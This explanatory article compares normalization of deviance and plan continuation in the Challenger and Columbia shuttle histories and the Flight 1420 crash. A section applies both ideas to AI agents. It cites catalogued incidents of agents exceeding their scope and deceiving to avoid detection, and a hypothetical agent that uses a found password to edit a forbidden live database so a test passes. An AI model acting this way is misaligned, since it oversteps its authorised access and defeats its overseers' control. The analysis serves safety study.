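# Normalization of deviance and in-the-moment plan continuation, in spaceflight, aviation and AI agents

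## What are normalization of deviance and plan continuation?

Normalization of deviance and plan continuation are two ways competent people continue an activity after it has become unsafe. Normalization of deviance happens over many operations, as a group comes to treat a departure from its original standard as normal. Plan continuation is carrying on with the original plan during a single operation despite cues that suggest changing it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" in the 1990s to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In the same decade, NASA psychologists studying airline accidents began writing about "plan continuation errors". More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied Vaughan's term to companies that keep running AI agents after seeing them misbehave.

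### A seal and a storm

On the morning of January 28, 1986, Challenger launched from Florida at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F in the hours before the launch, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. Earlier flights had also come back with damaged O-rings, and each time engineers studied the damage, made a fix that seemed to work, and recommended flying again. The shuttle had flown 24 times before that morning without losing a crew.

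American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas/Fort Worth for Little Rock, Arkansas, at about 10:40 p.m. on June 1, 1999, with 145 people aboard. The pilots knew from the start that thunderstorms might reach the airport before they did. On the way in they saw lightning, and controllers repeatedly reported shifting winds, gusts, heavy rain and falling visibility. The crew accepted a different runway to suit the wind, tried a quick visual approach, switched to an instrument approach when the weather got worse, and kept going. In the rush they forgot to arm the spoilers, the wing panels that help an airplane brake after landing. The airplane ran off the far end of the runway and hit the approach lights 24 seconds after touchdown. The captain and ten passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420*, gives two probable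 causes: the crew did not abandon the approach once severe storms had moved in, and they did not make sure that the spoilers had extended.

In both cases, people had information that, taken together, was a reason to stop. The cases differ in how long people had that information and what they did with it. The Challenger case developed over nearly ten years, and the Little Rock case over about seventy minutes.

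### Where the names come from

Vaughan, whose earlier work included a book on corporate crime, at first saw the Challenger accident as another case of misconduct rather than a gradual process. Managers seemed to have broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), an interview published as her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* came out, reports that she gave up this idea about halfway through a year of reading the testimony. She found that the actions the presidential commission on the accident had treated as violations were consistent with NASA's own rules, and the book took her eight more years.

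Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes a sequence of decisions rather than misconduct. Decision-makers first classed each technical problem as an escalated risk, then reclassified it as normal and acceptable after engineering analysis. No single decision looked extreme, but together they increased the amount of deviation that NASA would fly with. The journalist Jerry Useem, whose summary appears in the University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance*, adds that the engineers and managers sincerely believed nothing was wrong.

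In everyday use, "normalization of deviance" tends to mean that people repeatedly skip a safety procedure without consequence until skipping it becomes the custom. In the Challenger case, mostly the hardware deviated. The joint did not behave as its designers had predicted, while the people around it filled in the right forms and held the right reviews. The definition above covers both kinds of departure, but they call for different evidence and probably different remedies. The distinction comes up again with AI agents.

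The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) also applied the concept to the breakup of the shuttle Columbia that year, in a chapter comparing the two accidents. The chapter isn't independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a volume in NASA's history series.

The term "plan continuation" comes from research in the 1990s, when Judith Orasanu and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center in California looked for a common pattern in the decision errors that the NTSB had identified in airline accidents. Martin, Davison and colleagues (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, reported that about three quarters were "plan-continuation errors", in which the crew decided to go on with the original plan despite cues that suggested changing course. Orasanu and Martin (1998),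 in a related paper with nearly the same title, *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, described crews deciding to "go" in a "no go" situation, usually when the conditions were ambiguous or changing.

Pilots already had slang for plan continuation, calling it "press-on-itis" or "get-home-itis". *Risk Perception* (Orasanu, Fischer and Davison, 2002) mentions "get-home-itis" as a well-known term. Researchers added a definition narrow enough to use for counting cases.

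The label later shifted from "error" to "bias". Berman and Dismukes (2006), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Pressing the Approach*, define plan continuation bias as a deep-rooted tendency to continue with the original plan even when changing circumstances require a new one. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses the same phrase in its safety notice *CFIT and Plan Continuation Bias* (2022). Calling the behavior an "error" judges the decision, while calling it a "bias" explains the decision by something in the person who made it. The plain term "plan continuation" describes the behavior and leaves open whether it was wrong and why it happened.

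### What moves and what stays put

An anomaly is an observed departure from a design, rule or specification. A baseline is the standard against which people judge a new anomaly, and it may not be the written one. The two patterns differ mainly in the baseline.

Suppose a design allows no erosion of a seal. Flight 1 comes back with a little erosion, the engineers work out why the joint survived, and they clear the next flight. Some flights later, a seal comes back slightly more eroded. Under the design standard, reviewers should compare this erosion with zero, and all of it is a violation. Instead they compare it with the most erosion that any earlier flight has safely returned with, so they see only a small increase. If eₙ is the erosion on flight n, they are comparing eₙ with max(e₁, …, eₙ₋₁), which can rise after a safe return but never fall. This is simplified, since NASA also ran tests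 and calculated margins, but it captures what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board meant by calling the engineers' experience base an "elastic waistband".

The crew of Flight 1420 kept to their plan to land as the wind changed, and the NTSB found that they continued past the airline's maximum crosswind for landing. They did not stretch the limit in the same way, at least not that night, because nobody concluded that a higher one would be acceptable.

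Two more terms help explain what drives each pattern. Production pressure is the pull of schedule, cost and competition on decisions about safety, and it appears in both patterns. The shuttle program had a launch schedule to meet, and an airline crew has to consider passengers, fuel and an arrival time. Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from those meant to oversee it, without anyone concealing anything. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam. But senior reviewers relied on the project teams to understand the risk, so the reviews endorsed what the teams already believed.

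| | Normalization of deviance | Plan continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A group: engineers, managers and reviewers, some of whom join partway through | One person or a crew |
| Over how long | Many operations, often years | One operation, often minutes or hours |
| What changes | The standard that people actually apply | The situation, while plan and standard stay the same |
| What feeds it | Past operations that ended without harm | A goal already in hand, and the cost of giving it up |
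| Does anyone notice a departure? | Yes. People record it, analyze it and reclassify it as acceptable | Often only in part. The cues arrive in pieces, and the crew may not add them up or may underrate them |

The table separates the two patterns more cleanly than real cases do, especially in the row on what feeds each one. Berman and Dismukes argue that pilots who have often bent a procedure and landed safely come to accept greater risks without realizing it, and that each good landing reinforces what they call "deviant norms". A crew may therefore meet dangerous conditions with norms that have been drifting for years across a whole airline. Normalization can also resemble plan continuation, because a group that has publicly defended a decision finds it harder to reverse, much like a crew that has already started its descent.

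Outsiders apply these labels afterward, usually following an accident, when it is easy to see how the cues fit together. Orasanu and Martin warn that a decision's outcome is a poor guide to its quality, whether that outcome is good or bad. Two crews may make the same decision, yet only one may land safely through a sudden change of wind.

A near miss, an event that could have ended in harm but did not, is hard to interpret. In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three very cold nights on the pad and came back with signs that hot gas had eroded the main O-ring in a joint and reached the backup behind it. An engineer could take this as proof that the joint had almost failed or that the backup worked.

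### Runs and deployments

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It may write and test software, search the web, send messages or change files. A run is one execution of an agent on one task. A deployment is the decision to start or keep using an agent. An organization makes that decision repeatedly, even when nobody formally discusses it.

AI agents do produce anomalies. By mid-2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation group METR, listed 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both knowingly exceeded the scope it had been given and was deceptive, for example by acting to avoid detection.

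Suppose a company's coding agent has instructions never to touch the live customer database. On Monday a test keeps failing, so the agent uses a password it found in an old file to change a record in the live database, and the test passes. On Tuesday an engineer sees this in the log, adds a firmer instruction, and starts the agent on its next job. The agent does something similar on Friday and twice the following week. By summer the engineers have stopped writing up these events, because they have come to expect them and no customer has complained.

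Monday's run is a single operation, and it looks something like plan continuation because the agent met a block, had reason to stop and ask, and went ahead. What happens with the engineers is different and takes months. The people who decide to start another run have seen how the earlier ones went, much as NASA's engineers had seen the seals from earlier flights. If those people now judge a database edit against last month's edits and have forgotten the original instruction, their baseline has moved.

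A language model normally starts each run with no memory of the last one. What happened in one run can affect later runs if the agent leaves notes or files that they read, or if the developer trains the model further on what happened. Otherwise, an agent could break the same rule a hundred times and be no more tolerant of breaking it the hundredth time than the first. Any growing tolerance would be in the staff. It is easy to say that an agent is "normalizing" its behavior when all that anyone has seen is one long run, or a team getting used to what the agent does.

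The comparison with the shuttle is imperfect in a way that could matter. The shuttle took almost five years to fly its first 24 missions, and each one had to pass a formal safety review before launch. A company can start 24 agent runs in a minute with no review. It therefore has far more chances to notice an anomaly, but perhaps fewer occasions when someone has to say explicitly that the anomaly is acceptable.

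Vaughan's term has still caught on. In the blog post *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Willison (2025) recommended an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies it to AI. Willison worried that people may not guard against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, if no such attack has yet done spectacular economic damage. He uses the term in its everyday sense, for organizations that ignore safety protocols and get away with it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) goes further, treating normalization of deviance as an organizational and cultural problem of AI developers, and argues that they cannot defend against it until they recognize it as a distinct phenomenon.

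*Deviant Machines* (2026) examines that year's incidents involving AI agents at several organizations. It finds real parallels with the study of organizational accidents but treats normalization of deviance as a hypothesis, because one episode per organization cannot show repeated acceptance. Establishing the pattern requires evidence of an original standard, several departures from it, people who knew of them and could have stopped, and a shift in what those people counted as normal. A single alarming run supplies at most the first two or three. Establishing plan continuation requires evidence only of a plan, cues against it, and a decision to go on, so one good log may be enough.

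One accident can involve both patterns. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board began by asking why NASA had kept flying for years with foam breaking off the fuel tank, and why managers concluded, despite their engineers' concerns, that the piece that struck Columbia 81.9 seconds into its last flight was no threat. The first question is about normalization of deviance. The second resembles plan continuation, but if managers dismissed the strike because earlier strikes had done no harm, they may only have been applying a standard they inherited. An AI agent that bypasses a block could raise the same two questions if the engineers who launched it had watched it do so for months.

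## How did NASA come to accept O-ring erosion and foam strikes?

NASA accepted both problems openly. Before every launch, engineers and managers reviewed what had gone wrong on earlier flights and decided whether the shuttle could fly anyway. The shuttle was still an experimental vehicle and came back from every mission with anomalies, so it would hardly have flown if NASA had grounded the fleet for each one. Instead, they asked whether they understood an anomaly well enough to keep flying with it. They kept answering yes about the booster seals for more than four years of flying, and about the fuel tank's foam for more than twenty.

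### The booster joint

Thiokol made each booster in segments, and workers in Florida stacked them. Where two segments met, the rim of one fitted into a groove in the other, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint. The secondary ring was a backup for the primary. Putty packed in front of them was supposed to keep the hot gas away. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected the gas to touch the rings. The original standard therefore allowed no erosion.

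In 1977, years before the first flight, Thiokol engineers filled a motor case with water, raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor, and found that the joint opened, although they had predicted it would close. An opening joint takes the squeeze off the secondary O-ring, which may then fail to seal if the primary one burns through. Thiokol did not expect this to cause much trouble, but engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Alabama in charge of the boosters, did. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and in January 1979 he repeated the complaint in stronger terms in a memo he drafted for a superior to sign. The Commission found no reply. The program fitted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design, and certified the motor in September 1980.

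That November NASA classed the joint as Criticality 1R. Criticality 1 was for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and the R, for "redundant", meant that the joint had a backup. In the same entry, though, NASA conceded that it could not verify the backup once motor pressure passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum.

Shuttle O-rings first eroded in flight on the second mission, STS-2, in November 1981, when hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a joint between segments. Yet nobody raised it at any level of the readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not log it in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty and began testing other ways of applying it.

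In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted what Ray had been telling them about the secondary ring. NASA reclassified the joint from Criticality 1R, which meant it had a backup, to Criticality 1. The joint now broke a program rule that critical systems had to survive a single failure. NASA waived the rule on March 28, 1983, a week before STS-6 flew. Two NASA officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let STS-6 fly, but Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection.

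The documents quoted by the Rogers Commission show that NASA changed the joint's official classification from Criticality 1-R to the more serious Criticality 1. Accounts of this history often reverse the order, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board did in 2003. After the change, NASA kept making decisions as if the joint were still 1-R. Tracking documents at Thiokol and Marshall went on calling it 1-R long afterward, and several managers testified that they still thought the backup would work except when the parts of a joint fit together unusually badly.

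Erosion became a regular subject of review after STS 41-B in February 1984, which came back with two eroded primary rings. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. It calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring missing 0.095 inches had still held a seal. On that basis, the top-level review cleared the next flight and accepted that some erosion might happen. The margin was between five and six percent, and the calculation was valid only if the primary ring sealed in the first place.

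One precaution made the problem worse. Before launch, technicians checked the joint by pumping air between the two rings. At low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure made more holes in the putty, and each hole could focus the hot gas into a jet. On the nozzle joint, which had similar rings, the share of flights with erosion or escaping gas rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent as the pressure went up. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure the primary ring was working.

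### Two bad flights in 1985

STS 51-C flew in January 1985 with its seals at 53°F, the lowest temperature up to then, and was the first flight on which heat affected a secondary O-ring. Thiokol told Marshall in a detailed analysis that cold made escaping gas more likely, yet concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." By the time the matter reached the top-level review on February 21, an 18-page briefing had shrunk to one page that did not mention temperature. The reasons given for flying were that the seal would be exposed to hot gas only briefly and that it was redundant, although NASA had officially ruled out that redundancy two years earlier. The briefing relied on the review that had accepted the erosion on 41-B.

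Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back at different temperatures. At 100°F it kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

In June, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from STS 51-B and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had then eroded the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint" on the problem and then waived it for each of the next six flights. The failure was attributed to a leak check at the older, lower pressure that had missed a faulty ring, so nozzle joints were to be checked at 200 pounds too. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to Mulloy that if the model had been so wrong about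 the nozzle, it was also suspect for the joints between segments. Mulloy replied that those joints had already been getting the stronger check.

At a briefing that August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good secondary seal between segments was "most critical" and that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol set up a task force to fix the joint. In October, Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!" because the task force could not get the support it needed.

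In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in the tracking system. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's project director for the boosters, signed the request, though he noted in it that a full solution was still some way off. The following month he argued against launching Challenger. Brian Russell, who had supplied 17 reasons for closing the problem, later told the Commission that he had done so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy and a colleague called the entry a mistake, but because of it nobody flagged an open constraint at that flight's review.

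### Foam from the tank

The shuttle's external tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen, and a coat of foam kept ice from forming on it. The orbiter rode next to the tank, covered in heat-resistant tiles soft enough to mark with a thumbnail. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the original specification barred the tank from shedding debris. Because the designers relied on this rule, they required the orbiter's heat protection to survive only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a paperclip dropped from waist height.

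After the first shuttle flight in April 1981, Columbia needed more than 300 new tiles. Engineers said afterward that they would have had trouble clearing it for launch if they had known about the debris in advance.

In June 1983 a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near the struts that joined the external tank to the orbiter's nose. NASA recorded an In-Flight Anomaly, which some part of the agency had to solve or show to be harmless before the next launch. The orbiter's managers closed the anomaly by repairing the tiles. The review papers included nothing about why the foam had come off.

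The ramp shed foam again in 1990, and engineers responded by poking vent holes in nearby foam to release trapped gas. Then in June 1992 a piece of about 26 by 10 inches came off, and Columbia landed with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed the case as an "accepted flight risk", and another closed it as not a safety issue. These verdicts were incompatible, since accepting a risk means acknowledging that it exists. The first also fit poorly with NASA's definition of an accepted risk, which had to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Photographs showed the tank shedding foam on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures.

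NASA handled other debris in a similar way. After a flight in March 1992, inspectors found two gouges in the leading edge of Atlantis's right wing. The orbiter project closed the case as unexplained but probably caused by orbital debris, although the safety office was still worried two days before the next launch. No one noticed two ramp losses, in 1992 and 1994, until the Board asked for a search of the old film.

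By 1993 NASA had a new label for foam strikes, "in-family", which meant a problem that it had seen before, analyzed and understood. Performance outside the written limits could also qualify if the program approved it. This made past flights the baseline, as a 1997 flight showed. Columbia came back with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch, and engineers compared this with 71 similar flights and judged it "out-of-family". They changed the foam on part of the tank over nine more flights, until the shedding fell to an "acceptable level", and closed the anomaly. The Board commented that this level was simply what the shuttle had experienced before, although the specification had called for no shedding.

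On October 7, 2002, Atlantis lost another chunk of the ramp, 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA had recorded every earlier ramp loss it noticed as an In-Flight Anomaly, and its photo analysts recommended doing the same for this one. The program's managers chose a lower category and gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause. The report was due after the next launch, and the deadline was later moved past Columbia's flight too. Since the rules required reviewers to discuss only open anomalies, the review for Columbia's last mission did not mention the strike.

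At the October 31 review, NASA decided to keep flying. The tank project's manager wrongly claimed that the design and process had not changed, and argued that the chance of losing foam was no higher than before. NASA's safety office put the chance of losing foam there at 1 percent, partly because it left out three earlier losses and counted the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam. The Board counted seven losses in the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, or about one in ten.

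### Vaughan's sequence

In her book on Challenger, Vaughan found that the same sequence repeated throughout the booster's history. A signal of possible danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle launched. The next signal was then judged by the standard set in the previous round.

The response to STS 41-B followed every step in the normalization of deviance. Two O-rings came back eroded, a sign of possible danger that was acknowledged when Thiokol reported the problem and Marshall gave it a tracking number. The review found that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and that a ring eroded to 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. The top-level meeting accepted the possibility of erosion on March 30, 1984, and the next shuttle flew a week later. The following year, the reviewers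 of 51-C treated that acceptance as a reason in itself to accept erosion again.

The sequence fits the earliest events less well. Nobody took the STS-2 erosion through the formal reviews for the next flight, so the shuttle first flew with a known erosion problem because of an omission, before NASA had officially accepted any erosion. The first erosion in the joints between segments also remained the deepest there, so the damage did not climb steadily as the image of a slope suggests. Instead, the program kept flying with more kinds of problems, first erosion, then gas getting past a primary ring, and then heat reaching the secondary one.

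Vaughan distinguishes three kinds of confusing signal. A signal is mixed when trouble on one flight is followed by little or none on the next, so engineers think they have fixed it. This happened after STS-2, when two of the next three flights came back with clean seals and the other lost its boosters at sea. A weak signal seems unlikely to recur, such as the damage on 51-C, which Thiokol attributed to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. A routine signal occurs so often that it looks like normal operation, as erosion did in 1985 and foam strikes did for most of the program.

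The Rogers Commission compared seal temperature with heat damage in the joints between booster segments on all the earlier flights. It found damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, though they already had the data. It would have made the cold flight in January 1985 seem much less exceptional.

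### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan argues that the pattern persisted because the decisions, the pressure to fly and the structure of the organization reinforced one another. Each decision made sense to the people making it, given what they had learned from earlier ones, and every safe landing strengthened their belief that they were right.

Production pressure then discouraged managers from stopping flights to fix problems that seemed minor. They grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, when they saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for what looked like a nuisance. Before the Columbia accident, NASA had promised to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, which by the late summer of 2002 meant ten launches in under sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. The Columbia Accident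 Investigation Board thought this schedule appeared to have influenced how NASA treated the October 2002 foam strike, because delaying the next launch beyond early December would also have kept a station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit. At Thiokol the pressure was commercial. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer working on the seals, warned in July 1985 that the company might lose the booster contract to a competitor if it did not solve the seal problem.

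In the theory, structural secrecy explains why reviewers accepted the risk. Flight Readiness Review started with the contractor and rose through Marshall to headquarters, and the briefings got shorter on the way up. The top reviewers' job was to check that project teams had dealt with known problems, and a signed risk assessment counted as dealing with one. A House committee concluded in 1986 that the reviews had worked as designed and could not be expected to catch a flaw that the project's managers had already declared acceptable. Reviewers at each level ratified the decision from the level below, so a doubtful judgment by a few engineers gained the authority of the whole agency.

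The Rogers Commission collected statements that cast doubt on Vaughan's claim that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the O-ring joint "the secret seal", and NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said that he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that there was no reliable backup. Both had an interest in claiming ignorance after the accident. Still, some senior people seem to have known at most that the rings sometimes eroded, not that there might be no working backup.

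### How the two histories differ

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the decision histories of O-ring erosion and foam strikes identical in their trajectories, but it also recorded substantial differences. Nobody had expected gas to reach an O-ring, but NASA had planned for tile damage before the first flight. Launch, orbit and re-entry were all going to wear the tiles, so managers had budgeted money and time for replacing them. Foam strikes then looked like more of the same repair work.

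ERASE

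## Why do flight crews continue with a plan that has stopped being safe?

Flight crews seem to continue mainly because turning back requires a new decision and continuing doesn't. They have to make that decision with partial information, often in the busiest minutes of the flight. The main weakness of this explanation is that researchers based it largely on accident reports, which describe cases in detail but seldom include crews who continued and landed safely.

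### Three readings of the accident record

The research began with the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). US airlines flying larger aircraft had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The NTSB had run major investigations into 75 of them and named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor in 37. It reviewed those 37 files and counted 302 errors, where an error meant that someone in the cockpit did the wrong thing, did the right thing badly, or failed to act.

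Of these, the NTSB classed 51 as tactical decision errors, which occurred in 25 of the accidents. Captains made 49 of them. The most common was failing to go around, that is, to break off a landing and climb away to try again or go somewhere else. Captains failed to go around 16 times in ten accidents.

Orasanu and Martin found that crews making tactical decision errors often continued with their original plan, but some of that pattern came from how the NTSB had classified the errors. Its definition of a tactical decision error already included failing to change plans in response to a signal. In unclear cases, the NTSB also counted a wrong action as a failure to act if it merely kept the crew on their existing plan. A captain who kept descending without sight of the runway was therefore recorded as failing to go around. The rule is reasonable, but it makes the amount of continuation in that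 category unsurprising.

Three NASA researchers, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos, later studied 19 airline accidents. They treated pilot error as a symptom and looked for recurring conditions that would make any experienced pilot vulnerable. *Human Error or System Error* (Dismukes, 2009) lists plan continuation as one of several recurring themes, along with rising workload, juggling several tasks at once, and ambiguous situations. In 12 of the 19 accidents, the crew had only a few seconds to recognize and respond to something unexpected. This surprised the researchers, since most dangerous situations in flight do not need a fast reaction.

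### How a crew keeps going

Orasanu and Martin draw on research into how experts decide in real settings. An experienced person sizes up the situation, recalls an action that would suit it, and takes that action if it seems good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing". It is sensible when there is too little time to compare every option. But a crew on approach is already following a plan that seemed good enough, so they have little reason to look for another until something makes that plan seem inadequate.

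Signs of trouble often arrive gradually. The wind shifts, then the rain gets heavier, then the visibility drops, and the crew's understanding of the situation may lag behind. Each sign may also have a harmless explanation. A cloud hiding the runway could be the edge of the storm or a passing cloud, and pilots who do not notice the ambiguity can be quite confident in the wrong interpretation. According to Dismukes, pilots are also less sensitive to subtle changes when they expect conditions to stay the same.

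Changing the plan needs a justification that continuing does not. A diversion costs money, and the captain may have to explain it, which is harder when the evidence is mixed. In its Little Rock report, the NTSB cites NASA research and describes a natural tendency to stay with the original choice until the evidence against it is clear and overwhelming.

Waiting for clear evidence of danger is a poor standard for rare disasters. Suppose diverting costs $20,000 and a crash costs $200 million. With these invented figures, diverting is worth it once continuing adds more than a one-in-10,000 chance of a crash, and no pilot can detect a risk that small by looking at a storm. A crew that waits for clear evidence will continue far past the point where it should have diverted, and will still usually land safely.

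Orasanu and Martin also ask, but do not answer, whether crews see a diversion as a loss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains but take them when choosing between losses. A captain might then gamble on the weather rather than accept the certain delay of a diversion.

High workload also leads crews to continue with an unsafe plan. Dismukes describes workload as snowballing when pilots are fully occupied with immediate demands. They drop some tasks and react to each event as it comes, and stress narrows their attention further. They continue with the original plan by default, which makes them busier still and less able to think ahead when they most need to.

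Crews have fewer choices as they get closer to landing. Forty miles from the airport, they can slow down, circle, or fly somewhere else. A few hundred feet above the runway, they have seconds to decide, and climbing away may take them through the same weather as landing would.

The second pilot ought to help, but in the 37 accidents the NTSB studied, nobody challenged 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors. Twenty of those 28 were failures to act, which the NTSB suggested are hard to challenge because there may be no particular moment to speak up. A first officer can keep waiting in the hope that the captain will fix the problem, and may also worry that questioning the decision will look like questioning the captain's authority.

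### Misreading the situation or choosing the wrong action

Orasanu and Martin divide decision errors into two kinds. A crew may misread the situation and choose an action that would have suited a different one, or they may understand the situation and still choose the wrong action. A better weather display would help with the first kind of error but might do nothing for the second.

A Southwest Airlines landing at Burbank, California, in March 2000 looks like the second kind. Rosser (2025), in *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes*, recounts that the flight was almost two hours late and that a controller had kept it high and fast. The captain evidently knew he was going too fast, because when he called for full flaps he remarked that he knew they would not extend at that speed, and that it was all right. The crew had calculated a touchdown speed of 138 knots, but the airplane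 touched down at 180 and ran off the end of the runway.

Misreadings are easier to identify than wrong actions, at least in principle, because a crew's judgment of a storm's severity and arrival time can be checked against the actual storm. Wrong actions are easy to identify only when a rule prescribes the response, such as not landing when the crosswind is over the limit. If a crew is choosing between two acceptable airports, an investigator can usually say at most that they never considered one of them.

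The two authors suggest four factors behind these errors. Ambiguous cues may keep a crew from recognizing that they should change course. The crew may underestimate the risk, especially if they have come through a similar situation before. Their goals may conflict, since airlines want punctual flights and low fuel bills, and pilots care what other pilots think. Finally, they may not think through what will happen if they continue, which is harder under stress. The first two factors seem to lead mostly to misreading the situation and the other two to choosing badly, although a crew can have all four problems at once.

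### Flight 1420, minute by minute

The cockpit voice recorder from American Airlines Flight 1420 lets us follow this process closely. The flight left for Little Rock more than two hours late. At 10:54 p.m. the airline's dispatcher suggested the crew hurry to beat the thunderstorms, so hurrying became part of the plan. They had two alternate airports, Nashville and Dallas/Fort Worth, and enough fuel to divert or wait. The first officer later said the weather never led them to discuss either option.

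At 11:34 the controller reported a thunderstorm northwest of the airport and gusts of 44 knots. The crew thought the storm was about 15 miles away and that they had time, which the NTSB judged reasonable at that point. Two minutes later the pilots tried to remember the airline's crosswind limit for a wet runway. The captain said 20 knots and the first officer said 25. The first officer took out the manual, but the captain signaled to put it away. The captain was right about the wet runway, but the airline's limits were lower in poor visibility: 15 knots when pilots could see less than 4,000 feet along the runway, and 10 when they could see less than 1,800.

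At 11:39 the controller warned of wind shear, a sudden change of wind over a short distance. Dismukes counts nine separate pieces of information in the warning, more than the seven or so that the average person can hold in mind. The crew asked to land from the other direction to get a headwind. This was sensible, but it meant turning away from the airport, and the weather radar only covered the area ahead of the airplane. For about seven minutes the crew could not use it to see where the storm was relative to the airport. They responded by trying to land sooner, and asked for a short approach.

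By 11:47 heavy rain was falling at the airport. The controller reported wind from 350 degrees at 30 knots, gusting to 45. The first officer read it back as 030 degrees at 45 knots, and the controller did not catch the mistake. The runway pointed roughly northeast, so a wind from 030 degrees would have blown almost straight down it, with a crosswind of under 10 knots. The actual crosswind was 23 knots, or 34 in gusts, well over the limit of 15.

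At the same moment, the captain was worried about the visibility along the runway, which was 3,000 feet, and said that they could not land on that. The first officer answered, correctly, that the minimum was 2,400, and the captain said, "Okay, fine." This exchange is strong evidence that the crew cared about limits. According to Dismukes, they discussed whether it was legal to land but never whether they should continue the approach.

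So far, this looks like a misreading. But 37 seconds after the mistaken readback, the controller gave a second wind-shear alert, again with the wind direction at 350 degrees. Nobody acknowledged it. The captain responded to the wind by deciding to add 20 knots to the approach speed, but kept to the plan. The NTSB concluded that the crew should have recognized at this point that they could not land. If the captain took in the numbers, this was a wrong action in a case with a clear rule. If the alert didn't register in the busy cockpit, the crew were still misreading the situation. The recording doesn't show which happened, so the two kinds of error are harder to separate here than in theory.

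Soon afterward the visibility along the runway fell to 1,600 feet, below the minimum, but federal rules allowed a crew already on final approach to continue down to 200 feet before deciding whether to land. At 11:49 the captain called the situation "a can of worms". At about 400 feet the airplane drifted to the right. The first officer recalled saying "go around", but not in a very strong voice, and then looking at the captain, who was intent on flying. The airplane landed at 11:50.

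The crew had been extremely busy since lowering the landing gear two and a half minutes earlier, and neither pilot had armed the spoilers. Overloaded crews commonly fail by forgetting a step like that. Dismukes counts 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew, and in five of them the crew had forgotten a critical task.

Fatigue probably also contributed. Both pilots had been awake for about 16 hours. The NTSB's 1994 study compared six crews who had been awake for more than 13 hours on average with six who had been awake for about five hours. The crews who had been awake longer made 40 percent more errors, particularly in procedures and tactical decisions. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that fatigue may explain some of what looks like attachment to a plan.

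Rosser instead attributes the decision to the pilots' belief that they were invulnerable. This is one of five "hazardous attitudes" on a list the FAA uses in training, and Rosser argues that such attitudes lead to plan continuation. This explanation implies that the crew knew the wind was over the limit and carried on anyway. But the NTSB thought they probably did not know this at first, when they misheard the wind, and colleagues described the captain as a conservative pilot who used common sense. Rosser infers the attitude from the decision, which fits a crew who were tired, rushed and working from a wrong wind figure at least as well.

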